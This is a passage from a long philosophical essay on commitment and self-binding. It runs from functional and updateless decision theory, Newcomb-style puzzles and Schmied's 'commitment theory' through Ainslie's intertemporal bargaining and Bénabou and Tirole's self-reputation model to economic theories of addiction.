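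### Resolving, not reconsidering, and acting as if committed

Philosophers who want to replace re-optimisation have proposed quite different procedures. The simplest is Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, which would have let the woman hold out for her 100 without a fine. A resolute hitchhiker decides in the desert that he will pay, and he does so when he reaches town.

Michael Bratman and Richard Holton defend something like a habit of not reconsidering. People make plans partly because they can't deliberate all the time, and a plan saves them little effort if they reconsider it at every opportunity. Bratman argues that a tendency not to reconsider can be reasonable because it serves a person well over time, even if reconsidering would sometimes have been better. Holton applies this to resolutions, which he understands as intentions formed to withstand later desires. He thinks it can be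 rational for a person not to reconsider a resolution, even if she would reasonably abandon it if she did reconsider.

McClennen's agent can recognize that another option is better and still keep to the plan, whereas Holton's is safest if she never compares them. Avoiding the comparison is harder when something forces it on her, as a driver waiting by the cash machine would. Levy also reads Bratman as sympathetic to Kavka's view of the toxin, so an account of why plans should be stable needn't require anyone to drink the toxin.

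Resolute choice has a different weakness, which appears in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if she predicts that the agent will also take a second box containing $1,000. The agent then chooses. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its act can cause. It takes both boxes because its choice can no longer affect their contents, and it usually leaves with $1,000. Greene points out that the hitchhiker faces the same problem with the closed box opened, because he already has his lift by the time he has to pay.

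In the usual version, the agent learns about the predictor only after the predictor has filled the box, so a resolute chooser has no chance to make a resolution beforehand and does no better than anyone else. Greene therefore proposes that an agent should follow whichever plan would have had the best expected results at the start, before any prediction, whether or not the agent made that plan.

He has a good reason to go back to the very beginning. Suppose one psychologist gives the agent $1 billion if she predicts that it will accept a later offer of $1,000, and a second psychologist then gives it $1 million if he predicts that it will refuse. If both are right 90 percent of the time, an agent disposed to accept can expect about $900 million and one disposed to refuse about $101 million. But an agent making plans between the two predictions would choose to refuse, because whether it gets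 the billion is already settled. The advice to do what an earlier self would have committed to is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much earlier.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach similar behaviour by changing what the agent takes itself to be choosing. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both show 7336, though neither affects the other. In the same way, they argue, an accurate predictor and the agent both work out what the agent's decision procedure produces in a given situation. An agent following functional decision theory therefore chooses that procedure's output, and imagines that everything that depends on the output changes with it.

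In their notation, an agent using causal decision theory chooses the act *a* that maximizes

E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*),

and one using functional decision theory chooses the *a* that maximizes

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

Here *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* is its beliefs, and *G* is a map of what depends on what. "Do" means setting one item on the map and recalculating everything that follows from it. At the cash machine, the causal agent sets its physical act, finds that the lift is unaffected, and keeps the $1,000. The functional agent sets the output of its decision procedure on arriving in town. The driver's prediction depended on that output, so the agent compares paying after a likely rescue with a likely death in the desert, and pays.

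The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains this more simply. The hitchhiker has to predict his own later decision when he answers the driver, so his decision in town also determines what he could honestly have said in the desert.

The theory's weak point is its map of what depends on the decision procedure's output. Asking what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output is like asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 added up to something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody yet knows how to work out these dependencies from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

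*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes functional decision theory as a generalization of Wei Dai's *updateless* decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, and does not rule out possibilities even after seeing that they did not happen. Suppose that a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she expected it to hand over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $4,950 on average. The updateless agent therefore pays even though it sees that the coin landed tails and knows that it will get nothing in return, whereas the hitchhiker got his lift.

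### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The fourth premise is easiest to accept for an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if such an agent followed causal decision theory, it would conclude that it should stop using the theory for future problems of this kind. They count this against causal decision theory because they think a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the result and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

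However, the agent would not rewrite itself to follow functional decision theory perfectly. Suppose a driver examined it yesterday and based her prediction on what she found. Rewriting itself today cannot change what she saw. The agent would therefore design its new self to keep its commitments to predictors who examine it from now on, but to continue treating earlier predictions as settled.

The rewriting is also useless against anything that doesn't respond to what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, while smoking is harmless. A causal agent would pay to bind itself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor would see that it had done so. But it wouldn't pay to bind itself not to smoke, because that wouldn't change whether it has the lesion.

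Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the causal agent by arguing that predictors punish it for being unable to bind itself, not for being irrational. Greene finds this unconvincing. A hitchhiker with enough charm could persuade the driver to help him whatever she predicted, but it would be odd to say that hitchhikers who are left behind die because they lack charm. Greene thinks they die because of what they would have done in town.

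In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though most people who do so leave with much less. If he is right, a causal agent may have good reason to rewrite itself and still be correct to regard what it then does as a mistake.

### Commitment theory and Bomb*

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to end this dispute by splitting the subject in two. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how an agent should make its future self act irrationally. Schmied notes that almost everyone agrees that it is good to commit in advance to ignoring a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Schmied then proposes a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good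 to have committed to. A person who makes it will behave as functional decision theory requires, without having to believe that her choice determines the past or that a disastrous act is rational.

Schmied applies this to Bomb*, a revision of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb, which would take her hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a real bomb, which would burn her slowly to death. The boxes were filled by Omega, a long-dead predictor who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion such cases. He put the real bomb in the left-hand box only if he predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing it. Otherwise he put nothing in the left-hand box. Nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

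Under functional decision theory she takes the left-hand box and burns. Before Omega made his prediction, committing to that box would have looked sensible, because it would almost certainly have been empty and she would have avoided the cleaning. If the cleaning counts as a loss of 1 and burning to death as a loss of *L*, committing to the left-hand box has an expected loss of *L*/10²⁴, and committing to the right-hand box has an expected loss of about 1. The left is the better commitment unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning up glitter. A person who thinks it is that bad can substitute a milder injury and face the same problem.

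Schmied's committed agent reaches for the glitter bomb but finds that she can't betray her past self, and takes the left-hand box. Describing her choice as loyalty at least makes it recognizable as something a person might do. Schmied says that whether anyone could do it is an empirical question.

This is close to Parfit's view of the man who dies rather than give up his coconut, and it has the same advantage: nobody has to pretend that the last act is good for the agent. But it removes the reason that functional decision theorists would have given her for taking the left-hand box. She no longer believes that choice is rational, so only her attachment to the commitment keeps her from taking the other box.

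Readers of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* on LessWrong raised other difficulties. One thought it a mistake to give up the word "rational" before ruling out a theory on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied largely agreed, and said the new framing was mainly a way to talk to sceptics. Another reader could make sense of taking the bomb only if the woman might be a simulation, run by Omega to see what the real woman would do. That would give her a reason to take it, but Schmied had deliberately left simulations out of the story because a predictor doesn't need them.

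A third reader wondered whether the great commitment had just bound him to demanding $9 in every game in which two people must agree on how to divide $10 or both get nothing. This would be profitable if only he made the commitment, but two people who had both made it would get nothing when they played each other, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed in the post.

### Newcomb's Revenge, and committing in ignorance

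Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically good" because it covers only what it would be good to commit to. But a person who makes it still needs to know which commitments are good, and that depends on the kinds of predictors she will meet.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz uses a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge to show how a commitment can backfire. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in that problem. She has put $1 million in the closed box if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if it would take one. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon has judged them correctly, people committed to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000.

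Suppose that an agent will meet either Newcomb's predictor or Schwarz's demon, and that neither makes mistakes. Committing to take one box raises the agent's expected winnings only if the chance of meeting the predictor is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025, which is also the hitchhiker's threshold. An agent with no idea which meeting is more likely has no reason to commit either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares's partial answer is that a problem is unfair if it rewards people for *how* they decide, but not if it rewards them for what they will do. In Newcomb's problem, anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge no choice of boxes will help the agent. Schwarz thinks the two cases are alike, because each demon favours people with a certain disposition. The cases do differ, but the agent loses the million whether or not the demon was fair.

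A better defence is that demons of this sort are rare. One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people constantly trust those who seem trustworthy, and hardly ever punish them for what they would have done in another situation. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing, so ordinary cooperation may not be much like Newcomb's problem. Both points seem fair. The commenter gives a good reason to be reliable in a world like this one, but it depends on experience of how people behave, so an agent that committed itself before having any experience could not have used it.

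The ignorance is most serious for the updateless theories, because they base decisions on what the agent would have chosen when it knew very little. Greene illustrates this with Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory, under which an agent follows the strategy it would have chosen with its initial beliefs. If those are the beliefs it would have with no evidence at all, the hitchhiker's decision depends on the probability he would then have given to the driver not having made her prediction yet. If the payment is $500,000 and the driver's predictions are nearly perfect, he refuses to pay when that probability is below one half. It is hard to see why such a guess should determine whether he pays the driver after she has rescued him.

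Greene's own proposal lets the agent use more of what it has learned. If the hitchhiker discovers in town that the driver was guessing at random, he doesn't have to pay, because a plan to pay such a driver would never have been worth making. He still has to pay if all he has learned is that he is safe. So he can use new information about what kind of problem he is in, but not about how it turned out for him. Schmied mentions an attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) to free updateless agents from their uninformed early commitments, but doubts that it succeeds.

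### Whether the agent would change back

Suppose the hitchhiker has adopted one of these procedures and is standing at the cash machine. Judged by his old standard, going back to his old way of deciding for a minute would gain him $1,000. If the new procedure requires him to keep his promises but still lets him choose his procedure by the old standard, he will change back, and the driver will have foreseen it. The procedure therefore also has to cover the decision to give it up.

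Functional decision theory does cover the decision to change procedures. A driver who can predict whether the hitchhiker will pay can also predict whether he will change his procedure to avoid paying. If the hitchhiker were the kind of person who would change back, the driver would probably have left him in the desert, so the theory gives him no reason to change. McClennen's resolute chooser gets the same stability only if he has also resolved not to give up resolute choice.

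Stability of this kind is easy to achieve and is little evidence that a decision procedure is good. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a deliberately foolish theory under which an agent always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. If the agent's options were labelled "keep" and "switch", it would keep the theory forever, because "keep" comes first.

A sensible agent would want a way out if the world turned out to be full of Schwarz's demons, or if, like Joe, it kept meeting people who threatened it by mistake. In advance, it can adopt a procedure that stops applying if the agent finds evidence of either. This exception does little harm as long as the evidence must be about the world in general and the agent can't easily persuade itself that it has found some.

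The woman in Bomb* could not have protected herself in this way. She would have needed the exception "unless I see a bomb", but if she had included it, Omega would have predicted that she would take the right-hand box and would have put the bomb in the left-hand one. To keep the commitment, she has to give no weight to the bomb, although she can see it and wants very much to live.

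## Whether a commitment holds against one's own impulses

A smoker who has resolved to quit also has to ignore something that she can see and wants. The father and the hitchhiker benefit because other people respond to their commitments. No predictor has rewarded the smoker in advance for refusing a cigarette, and no robber will leave when he sees that she is immune, so she needs a commitment that helps even when it can influence only her.

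### The robber and the craving

The robber wanted the gold, but a craving for a cigarette has no further purpose for the smoker to frustrate. If she ignores a craving on Monday morning, no one learns that cravings don't work on her, and she may have another after lunch. Refusing may weaken her cravings over the months, but it can't deter them.

The robber was also a separate person, whereas the smoker's wish to smoke is her own. The wish would be less her own if smoking were only a reflex. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, compare her with a driver who has changed jobs and sets off for her old office by mistake. The driver corrects herself without a struggle as soon as she notices, but a relapsing smoker who notices that she is on her way to buy cigarettes keeps going. Wang and Monterosso conclude that people keep up bad habits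 partly because they still want what the habit gets them. The neuroscientists Everitt and Robbins disagree in the case of addiction. They think the behaviour becomes automatic and the felt craving may be a rationalization after the fact. If they are right, the smoker has even less in common with the father, because her behaviour no longer depends on what she expects to get from it.

The person being tempted is the smoker herself, so she also knows everything about her plan. A robber might not know that the safe has a time lock or that the neighbours have heard him, but the smoker knows where she hid the last packet and which friends will give her a cigarette if she asks twice.

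The father's drug had to last only about fifteen minutes, but the smoker's cravings may return every day for months. A drug that made her indifferent to reasons for that long would harm her more than the robber's visit harmed the father. She would also hold the antidote and, unlike the father, would drink it willingly, because when she is tempted, she wants to undo the commitment.

A commitment that removes the option can hold despite all these differences, as long as she can't restore the option. It doesn't depend on how well she understands it or how often she is tempted. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, cite an experiment in which pigeons consistently chose a small helping of food immediately over a larger one later. Some of these pigeons would peck a key beforehand that made the small helping unavailable, so they needed no willpower to wait for the larger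 one.

In an online discussion of decision theory, one commenter objected to the advice never to give in to threats because humans can't rewrite themselves much. Another answered that people who are already inclined to refuse don't need to rewrite themselves to do so. The reply was that some people can't simply resolve to stop smoking and would have to find a way to prevent their future selves from smoking. The defender of the advice agreed about smoking but thought this was irrelevant to threats. Both seem to have been right about their own example, which suggests that someone who can refuse to give in to threats may still be unable to quit smoking.

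In another exchange, someone who had heard inner conflict compared to a hostage crisis asked what would stop the impulsive side from breaking its promises or "being clever". The answer was that every approach has problems, and that telling other people about a commitment helps because they will remind you of it. This advice is sensible, but it relies on outside parties, and the problem arose because there was no outside party.

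### Keeping a resolution and keeping a promise

If the smoker can't use the father's drug, she might still rely on Gauthier's argument for keeping one's word. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) tests this by comparing two cases.

The first comes from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. The second farmer will help with the first harvest only if he expects help with his own, but by then the first farmer will have his crop in and will gain nothing by returning the favour. Gauthier recommends that the first farmer give an assurance that he will help in return and keep it, provided that keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never given it. The second farmer will help if he knows that the first decides this way.

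In the second case, a woman plans to watch one TV episode in her coffee break. Beforehand, she prefers one episode to none and none to two, because after two she won't finish her work. When the first episode ends, she prefers two to one, though she still prefers one to none. A sophisticated chooser would foresee this and watch nothing. If the woman instead resolves to watch one, Gauthier's test seems to require her to stop when it ends, because even then she prefers one episode to none, and she would have watched none without the resolution.

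The paper's objection is that the farmer can use his preferences to judge which way of deciding serves him best because they never change, while the viewer's do. After the first episode, a way of deciding that lets her watch the second serves her best. Gauthier later pointed out that a tempted person usually still wants to resist similar temptations in future, so she has reason to adopt a general policy of resisting. But while she is tempted, she most prefers a policy of giving in today and resisting from tomorrow. Even if she agrees that people who allow no exceptions do better in life, she can still make this one exception.

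McClennen, the defender of resolute choice, thought of a person's earlier and later selves as partners who all do better by cooperating. The paper finds no way to make this work. If the selves are separate people, the later one never agreed to anything, like a farmer who comes back from a rest to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field without asking. If they are the same person, she has changed her mind, and holding her to the plan would be as odd as insisting on helping a farmer who no longer wants help.

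This problem has two possible solutions, but neither applies to every temptation. If the first episode clouded the woman's judgement without changing her underlying desires, watching a second is a mistake, and explaining why requires no theory of resolutions. If her desires are compatible with either preference, she has a reason to settle on one, because wavering could leave her with no television at all. But if her underlying desires have changed, the argument that worked for the farmer gives her no reason to stop.

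### Resolve and suppression

How people resist temptation is a different question from whether they have reason to. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) argues that the word "willpower" covers two separate abilities, which he compares to tactics in a legislature. A person who wants to leave a chocolate uneaten can use what he calls *resolve*, making more than that one chocolate depend on the choice, as a legislator might save an unpopular measure by attaching it to a larger bill that the others like. She can also use *suppression*, keeping herself from thinking about how good the chocolate would taste, as a legislator might hold the floor to keep opponents from speaking.

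People use suppression all the time. It lets someone who has decided to jump over a puddle finish the jump without reconsidering halfway. But it takes continual effort, and it lapses when the person asks whether the effort is worth it. Some psychologists have compared it to a muscle that tires with use. Ainslie doubts this because people who only expected a demanding task lost as much self-control as people who had completed one. He also notes that attempts to repeat the original experiments while correcting for bias have found a small effect or none. He thinks people stop suppressing an urge because the effort no longer seems worthwhile.

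He also counts Holton's advice not to reconsider resolutions as a sophisticated form of suppression. If that is right, a decision procedure that works by not weighing the alternative is best suited to short temptations. It might help the smoker get through a party, but it is unlikely to keep her from smoking for a year.

Someone using resolve does weigh the alternative, but she weighs a whole series of choices against it. Suppose that the woman from the earlier example can choose between 60 at once and 100 a day later on every day from Tuesday to Friday, with *k* still at 1 per day. Considered alone, Tuesday's 60 beats the 100, which is worth only 50 to her. But if she could decide on Tuesday for all four days, taking the 60 each time would be worth

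60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125,

and waiting each time would be worth

50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3.

She would therefore choose to wait. Three days would not be enough, because taking the 60 would total 110 and waiting would total 108.3.

Under hyperbolic discounting, grouping the choices helps because Tuesday's 60 gains a lot from being near, while the later 60s gain much less. Each extra day therefore adds more to the value of waiting than to the value of giving in. An exponential discounter gains nothing from grouping. With a daily factor of one half, she values four days of giving in at 112.5 and four days of waiting at 93.75, the same ratio as 60 to 50.

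Ainslie and Monterosso tested whether grouping has this effect in animals. They had eight rats choose between getting some sugar water immediately and a larger amount three seconds later. When each choice determined what a rat would get on three trials in a row, all eight accepted more delay than when they chose one trial at a time. However, the experimenters did the grouping for the rats.

### Why waiting depends on self-trust

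On Tuesday, the woman can't make Wednesday's choice. She can take the 60 today and plan to wait on the other three days, which is worth 60 + 78.3 = 138.3 to her, more than either consistent plan. Ainslie observes that a plan with an exception for today always looks better than a plan without one. The television viewer had the same problem, and grouping the choices helps only if something ties today's choice to the later ones.

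He thinks self-prediction connects them. People know that their preferences are unstable, and their best evidence of how they will behave next time is how they behave now. If the woman takes the 60 on Tuesday, she has reason to expect that she will take it on Wednesday. If she therefore treats Tuesday as a test case, she is following a personal rule, a resolution that makes each choice a precedent for all similar ones.

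For her to wait, she has to believe that a good deal depends on the precedent. Waiting on Tuesday costs her 10. If her later selves wait on the other three days, she gains 78.3 − 65 = 13.3 compared with giving in on all of them. Suppose for simplicity that they will either all wait or all give in, and that the chance of their waiting is *p* if she waits today and *q* if she doesn't. Waiting today is worthwhile only if

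13.3 × (*p* − *q*) > 10,

so her waiting has to raise the chance that they will wait by more than 0.75.

If she thinks her later selves will probably follow her example either way, with *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, she waits. If she has failed so often that she gives them only a 0.6 chance of waiting even after a good start, she takes the 60 whatever she believes about *q*. But confidence can also lead her to give in. If she is certain they will wait after a good start and thinks they have an even chance of waiting after a bad one, the difference between *p* and *q* is only 0.5, and she decides to make an exception.

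The required difference becomes smaller as the series gets longer.

| Days in the series | Taking 60 every day | Waiting every day | Rise in the chance of later waiting needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | No rise is enough |
| 3 | 110 | 108.3 | No rise is enough |
| 4 | 125 | 128.3 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 155.6 | 171.8 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 175.7 | 202 | 0.28 |

The series also has to keep going. If it ended on Friday, the woman would have only three choices left on Wednesday, too few for any precedent to make waiting worthwhile. She would take the 60, and if she foresaw this on Tuesday, she would take it then too. A resolution to be good for exactly four days therefore fails, but an open-ended one may succeed because she always has more days ahead.

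Ainslie calls this process *intertemporal bargaining* and compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each self can cooperate with the others or give in. Later selves can't punish an earlier one, because it is already gone. But they will give in for their own reasons if they lose faith in the plan, and this prospect deters the earlier self much as a threat would. No self has to keep a bargain it would now prefer to break, so Ainslie's account partly avoids the problem with McClennen's partners. The woman waits on Tuesday because she prefers to, given what she expects to follow.

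Ainslie and Monterosso imagine a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, she sees no point in refusing one today. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she has little reason to refuse, because one cigarette will do no harm. In the notation above, both predictions make *p* and *q* equal. The smoker has a reason to hold out only while her future is in doubt and seems to depend on what she does now. For this reason Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, treats personal responsibility as part of how the will works, since someone who thinks a lapse has nothing to do with her has no precedent to protect.

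The best evidence that people think like this comes from an experiment by Kirby and Guastello, which Bénabou and Tirole (2004) describe in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. For each participant, the experimenters found two payments six days apart that produced a preference reversal. They then told the participants that they would face the same choice five times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time. A third switched to waiting for the later payment. When the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46 percent switched, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion had made the difference. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 percent switched.

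The gap between a third and 84 percent probably reflects how much weaker a precedent is than a binding choice. Most of these people would have waited if someone had linked the five choices for them, but they could not or did not do so themselves.

### A person who can't remember how it felt

Ainslie's account doesn't explain why the woman's choice on Tuesday should change what she expects on Wednesday. If she already knows how strong her will is, she learns nothing by watching herself. The economists Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people are unsure how strong their will is and can't accurately recall how strong a past temptation felt, but can remember what they did and judge themselves by that.

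Their model covers two days, each with a morning and an afternoon. In the morning, a person either indulges straight away or tries to abstain. If she tries, a craving comes in the afternoon and she either holds out or gives in. Suppose indulging straight away is worth 3 to her but feels like 5 because it is close. Holding out is worth 6, which is a benefit of 10 minus a discomfort of 4, and trying but giving in is worth 4. If *r* is the chance she assigns to having a strong will, trying is worth 6*r* + 4(1 − *r*) to her in the morning. She tries only if this is more than 5, which means *r* must be above one half.

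By the afternoon, holding out will bring her 6 more than giving in, but the discomfort feels larger than it did in the morning. The discomfort feels like 5 if her will is strong, so she holds out, but it feels like 6.5 if her will is weak, and on the last day she gives in.

On the first day, a weak-willed person also has tomorrow to consider. If she gives in and remembers it, she will conclude tomorrow that her will is weak and won't even try, which would leave her with 3 that day instead of 4. As long as she began with *r* above one half, and ignoring any discounting between the two days, holding out is worth the extra 0.5 of discomfort today if she has more than an even chance of remembering a lapse. She holds out to keep her good opinion of herself, even though that opinion is wrong.

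Keeping a diary or sorting money into labelled envelopes can therefore help because it makes lapses harder to forget, even though it removes no options. The model also implies that precommitment can work in the short term but leave someone more dependent on outside control later. If strict parents force a child to behave, she learns nothing about her own willpower. As an adult with little confidence in it, she may not try to restrain herself and may look for more outside control instead. Bénabou and Tirole find that outside control does help people whose confidence is so low that they would not have tested themselves anyway.

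Their account fits many observations, but they acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation gives personal rules their force. Ainslie and Monterosso think that controlled experiments on such self-prediction are probably impossible.

### How rules break, and what they cost when kept

People who abandon a personal rule usually decide that it doesn't apply today, rather than that it was a bad rule. The smoker may allow herself a cigarette on her birthday, and Ainslie thinks the rule can survive this because birthdays are rare and she can't add more of them. An exception for stressful days is much more dangerous, because almost any day will seem stressful when she wants a cigarette.

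Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar result by letting the strength of the craving vary. If people can tell afterwards whether a lapse had a good excuse, those with enough confidence can follow a flexible rule that lets them give in on the hardest days. If they can always produce an excuse, the flexible rule stops working. They then either lose some self-control or become too strict, holding out even when giving in would be sensible, because they could not trust the excuse later.

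When a rule breaks, the damage can be much larger than the lapse itself. The smoker has been resisting for the sake of a future without cigarettes, and one cigarette makes that future less believable, so she has less reason to resist the next craving. Psychologists call this the abstinence violation effect. She held out only because she expected a lapse to ruin her chances, and if she lapses, she will probably still believe this, which makes it harder to resist again.

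A person who lapses may protect her confidence elsewhere by deciding that the lapse belongs to a special category. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak in class, loses her nerve and concludes, "I can't talk in class". This saves her from doubting her courage in general, but in class she has no confidence in her resolve left to protect, so she stops trying. Ainslie and Monterosso think some phobias and addictions develop this way, as areas of life where a person has learned to expect only failure.

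She may also avoid noticing the lapse. Losing count lets her smoke and still believe in the rule. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her to a country that has threatened war under certain conditions and would rather not find out that those conditions have been met. They suggest that this is how people overspend despite a strict budget, and how people who "eat like a bird" gain weight.

Rules can do harm even when people keep them. They work best with things that are easy to count, such as money, calories or cigarettes, so a person who relies on them may neglect what she can't count. Someone with a strict rule for saving can become a miser, and someone who resolves never to be at the mercy of her feelings may lose the benefit of close relationships. Ainslie and Monterosso say that a choice can come to matter more as a precedent than for its immediate value, which gives the person's conduct a "legalistic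 quality".

Some people bind themselves to enjoy something because they expect their own thrift to prevent it. In an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson that Bénabou and Tirole report, about a quarter of participants chose a prize such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would have spent the cash on something like the rent. Only 8 percent turned down the cash when the alternative was credit towards groceries.

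A person who is too strict with herself may find enjoyment in worse ways. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that if an alcoholic's rules make her sober life barren enough, occasional binges may serve even her long-term interests by giving her a kind of experience the rules exclude. If so, teaching her to follow her rules more strictly would make things worse.

### Threats against oneself

Some people strengthen a resolution by making the consequences of breaking it worse. One online writer described swearing oaths to himself in the belief that a single failure would doom him to a life of laziness. A reader objected that this created a disaster that would not otherwise exist. The writer limited the risk by swearing for only a month at a time, because waiting a month felt bearable and "never again" did not. The shorter oath eases the fear of failure, but its fixed end date also creates the problem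 of the series that ends on Friday.

It is hard to see why someone would carry out such a threat against herself. Suppose a woman can choose an outcome worth 0, 1 or 2 every day, and she discounts each further day by a tenth. She believes that if she ever departs from her routine of choosing 1, all her later selves will choose 0. Keeping to the routine is worth 10 to her, and choosing 2 once, followed by 0 every day after, is worth only 2. So she keeps to the routine and never tests her belief, though choosing 2 every day would be worth 20. But if she did choose 2, she would gain nothing the next day by carrying out the threat, and she could choose 2 again.

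*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post written under Richard Ngo's mentorship, formally models a person as a sequence of "temporal instances", each of which makes its best choice given what it expects its successors to do. In the post's example, every instance has the same preferences and predicts its successors correctly, yet they settle on a poor routine. So a person can do badly through distrust alone, without any preference reversal.

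One of the post's informal examples is Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't trust himself to work hard tomorrow, so he stays up working tonight. This leaves him tired the next day, which probably reinforces his distrust. Trusting himself for one night would solve the problem, but he has no evidence that he can be trusted, and he won't get any as long as he stays up.

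The post also mentions a model by de Font-Reaulx (2025) of how such trust might develop. A person's "day" self makes commitments that the "night" self has to carry out. The night self has an incentive to keep them because the game is repeated and it can build a reputation. The post objects that this assumes the same day self and night self return every time, although each round is supposed to be a different day. If tonight's self is gone tomorrow, it won't be there to use its reputation, so it needs some reason to care about the later selves who will benefit.

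According to the post, people probably don't often reason about their future selves in this way. A recovering alcoholic who refuses a drink does not usually work out how drinking would affect her predictions about herself. Sobriety has become part of who she is, and drinking would bring on an existential crisis. The post proposes that a shared identity replaces this calculation, because a person's self at each moment can respect that identity and trust her selves at other times to do the same. On this view, the threat of lasting self-punishment is credible only from someone whose identity is one of complete distrust.

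Ainslie could accept much of this. He says that a person need not be aware of any bargain, and that she may be staking her self-esteem, her good character or the approval of a dead relative. The post concedes that people may reason this way unconsciously. But an identity can also keep a person to a rule that no longer serves her. The post describes Charlie, who also thinks of herself as hard-working and feels too guilty to go to bed early after a slack day. She trusts her later selves well enough, but her view of herself as a hard worker now keeps her from getting the rest she needs to work.

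The angel example gives a way to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose the angel promises the recovering alcoholic that she will never drink after tonight, even if she drinks now. If she has been refusing only to protect her expectations about herself, she no longer has a reason to refuse. Many people in her position would probably still refuse, and if so, being sober tonight matters to them for its own sake.

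## How addiction defeats a commitment

The recovering alcoholic who would refuse tonight's drink even with the angel's guarantee has a commitment that works, but most resolutions to give up an addictive drug fail, often within days. In 2000, 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 percent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 percent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, cite these figures among the facts that any theory of addiction should explain.

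Addiction is the standard example of a defeated commitment because people who relapse have often sincerely resolved to stop and know what they will lose if they fail. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) repeats Avrum Goldstein's account of Charlie T., a former heroin addict who had gone a long time without the drug. A craving overwhelmed Charlie and he rushed out to find heroin, though he knew at the time that it was disastrous.

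It is hard to tell whether Charlie came to prefer heroin or still preferred to stay clean but lost the ability to act on that preference. Economists have modeled both possibilities, and the models lead to different conclusions about whether he should have wanted someone to stop him.

### An addict with a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy deny that addiction requires any failure. They imagine a person who plans her whole life's consumption at once and has no reason to depart from the plan unless her circumstances change. She discounts the future at a constant rate, so her preferences don't reverse.

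In their model, past use of a drug builds up like a stock of capital, which grows with each dose and wears off over time. A larger stock makes the next dose more attractive, but it also lowers her well-being. She knows both facts and takes them into account. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for her if using more of it now leads her to use more later, which happens when

(*σ* + 2*δ*)*a* > *b*.

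Here *σ* is the rate at which she discounts the future and *δ* is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. The term *a* measures how much past use increases her appetite for more, and *b* measures how steeply the harm grows as past use accumulates. An impatient person is therefore more prone to addiction, but a patient person can also become addicted if *a* is large enough.

With a strongly addictive drug, the stock has a tipping point. Above it, her best plan is to use more and more until she settles at a high level, and below it, to stop. A stressful period can push her stock above the tipping point. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who took up heroin in Vietnam, some of whom stayed addicted after the stress had gone. The tipping point also explains why people end strong addictions abruptly. Since using now is attractive mainly to someone who will go on using, a person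 who decides to stop has little reason to taper.

Becker and Murphy think that heavy drinkers who say they want to stop but can't are like single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will change when they find a way to raise the long-term benefits far enough above the short-term costs. A smoker who fails to quit with a clinic and then with chewing gum may be sensibly looking for an easier way to do it.

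A person like this has no use for precommitment. If she expects to smoke tomorrow, smoking is part of the plan she endorses today, and if she expects not to, she doesn't need a fine to stop her. Bernheim and Rangel point out that she might enter a rehabilitation clinic to avoid things that make her crave the drug, but she would prefer one that also supplied the drug on request. They add that she would have no reason to take disulfiram, a medicine that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, because she could simply choose not to drink. Yet addicts do enter clinics that keep the drug from them, and some do take disulfiram.

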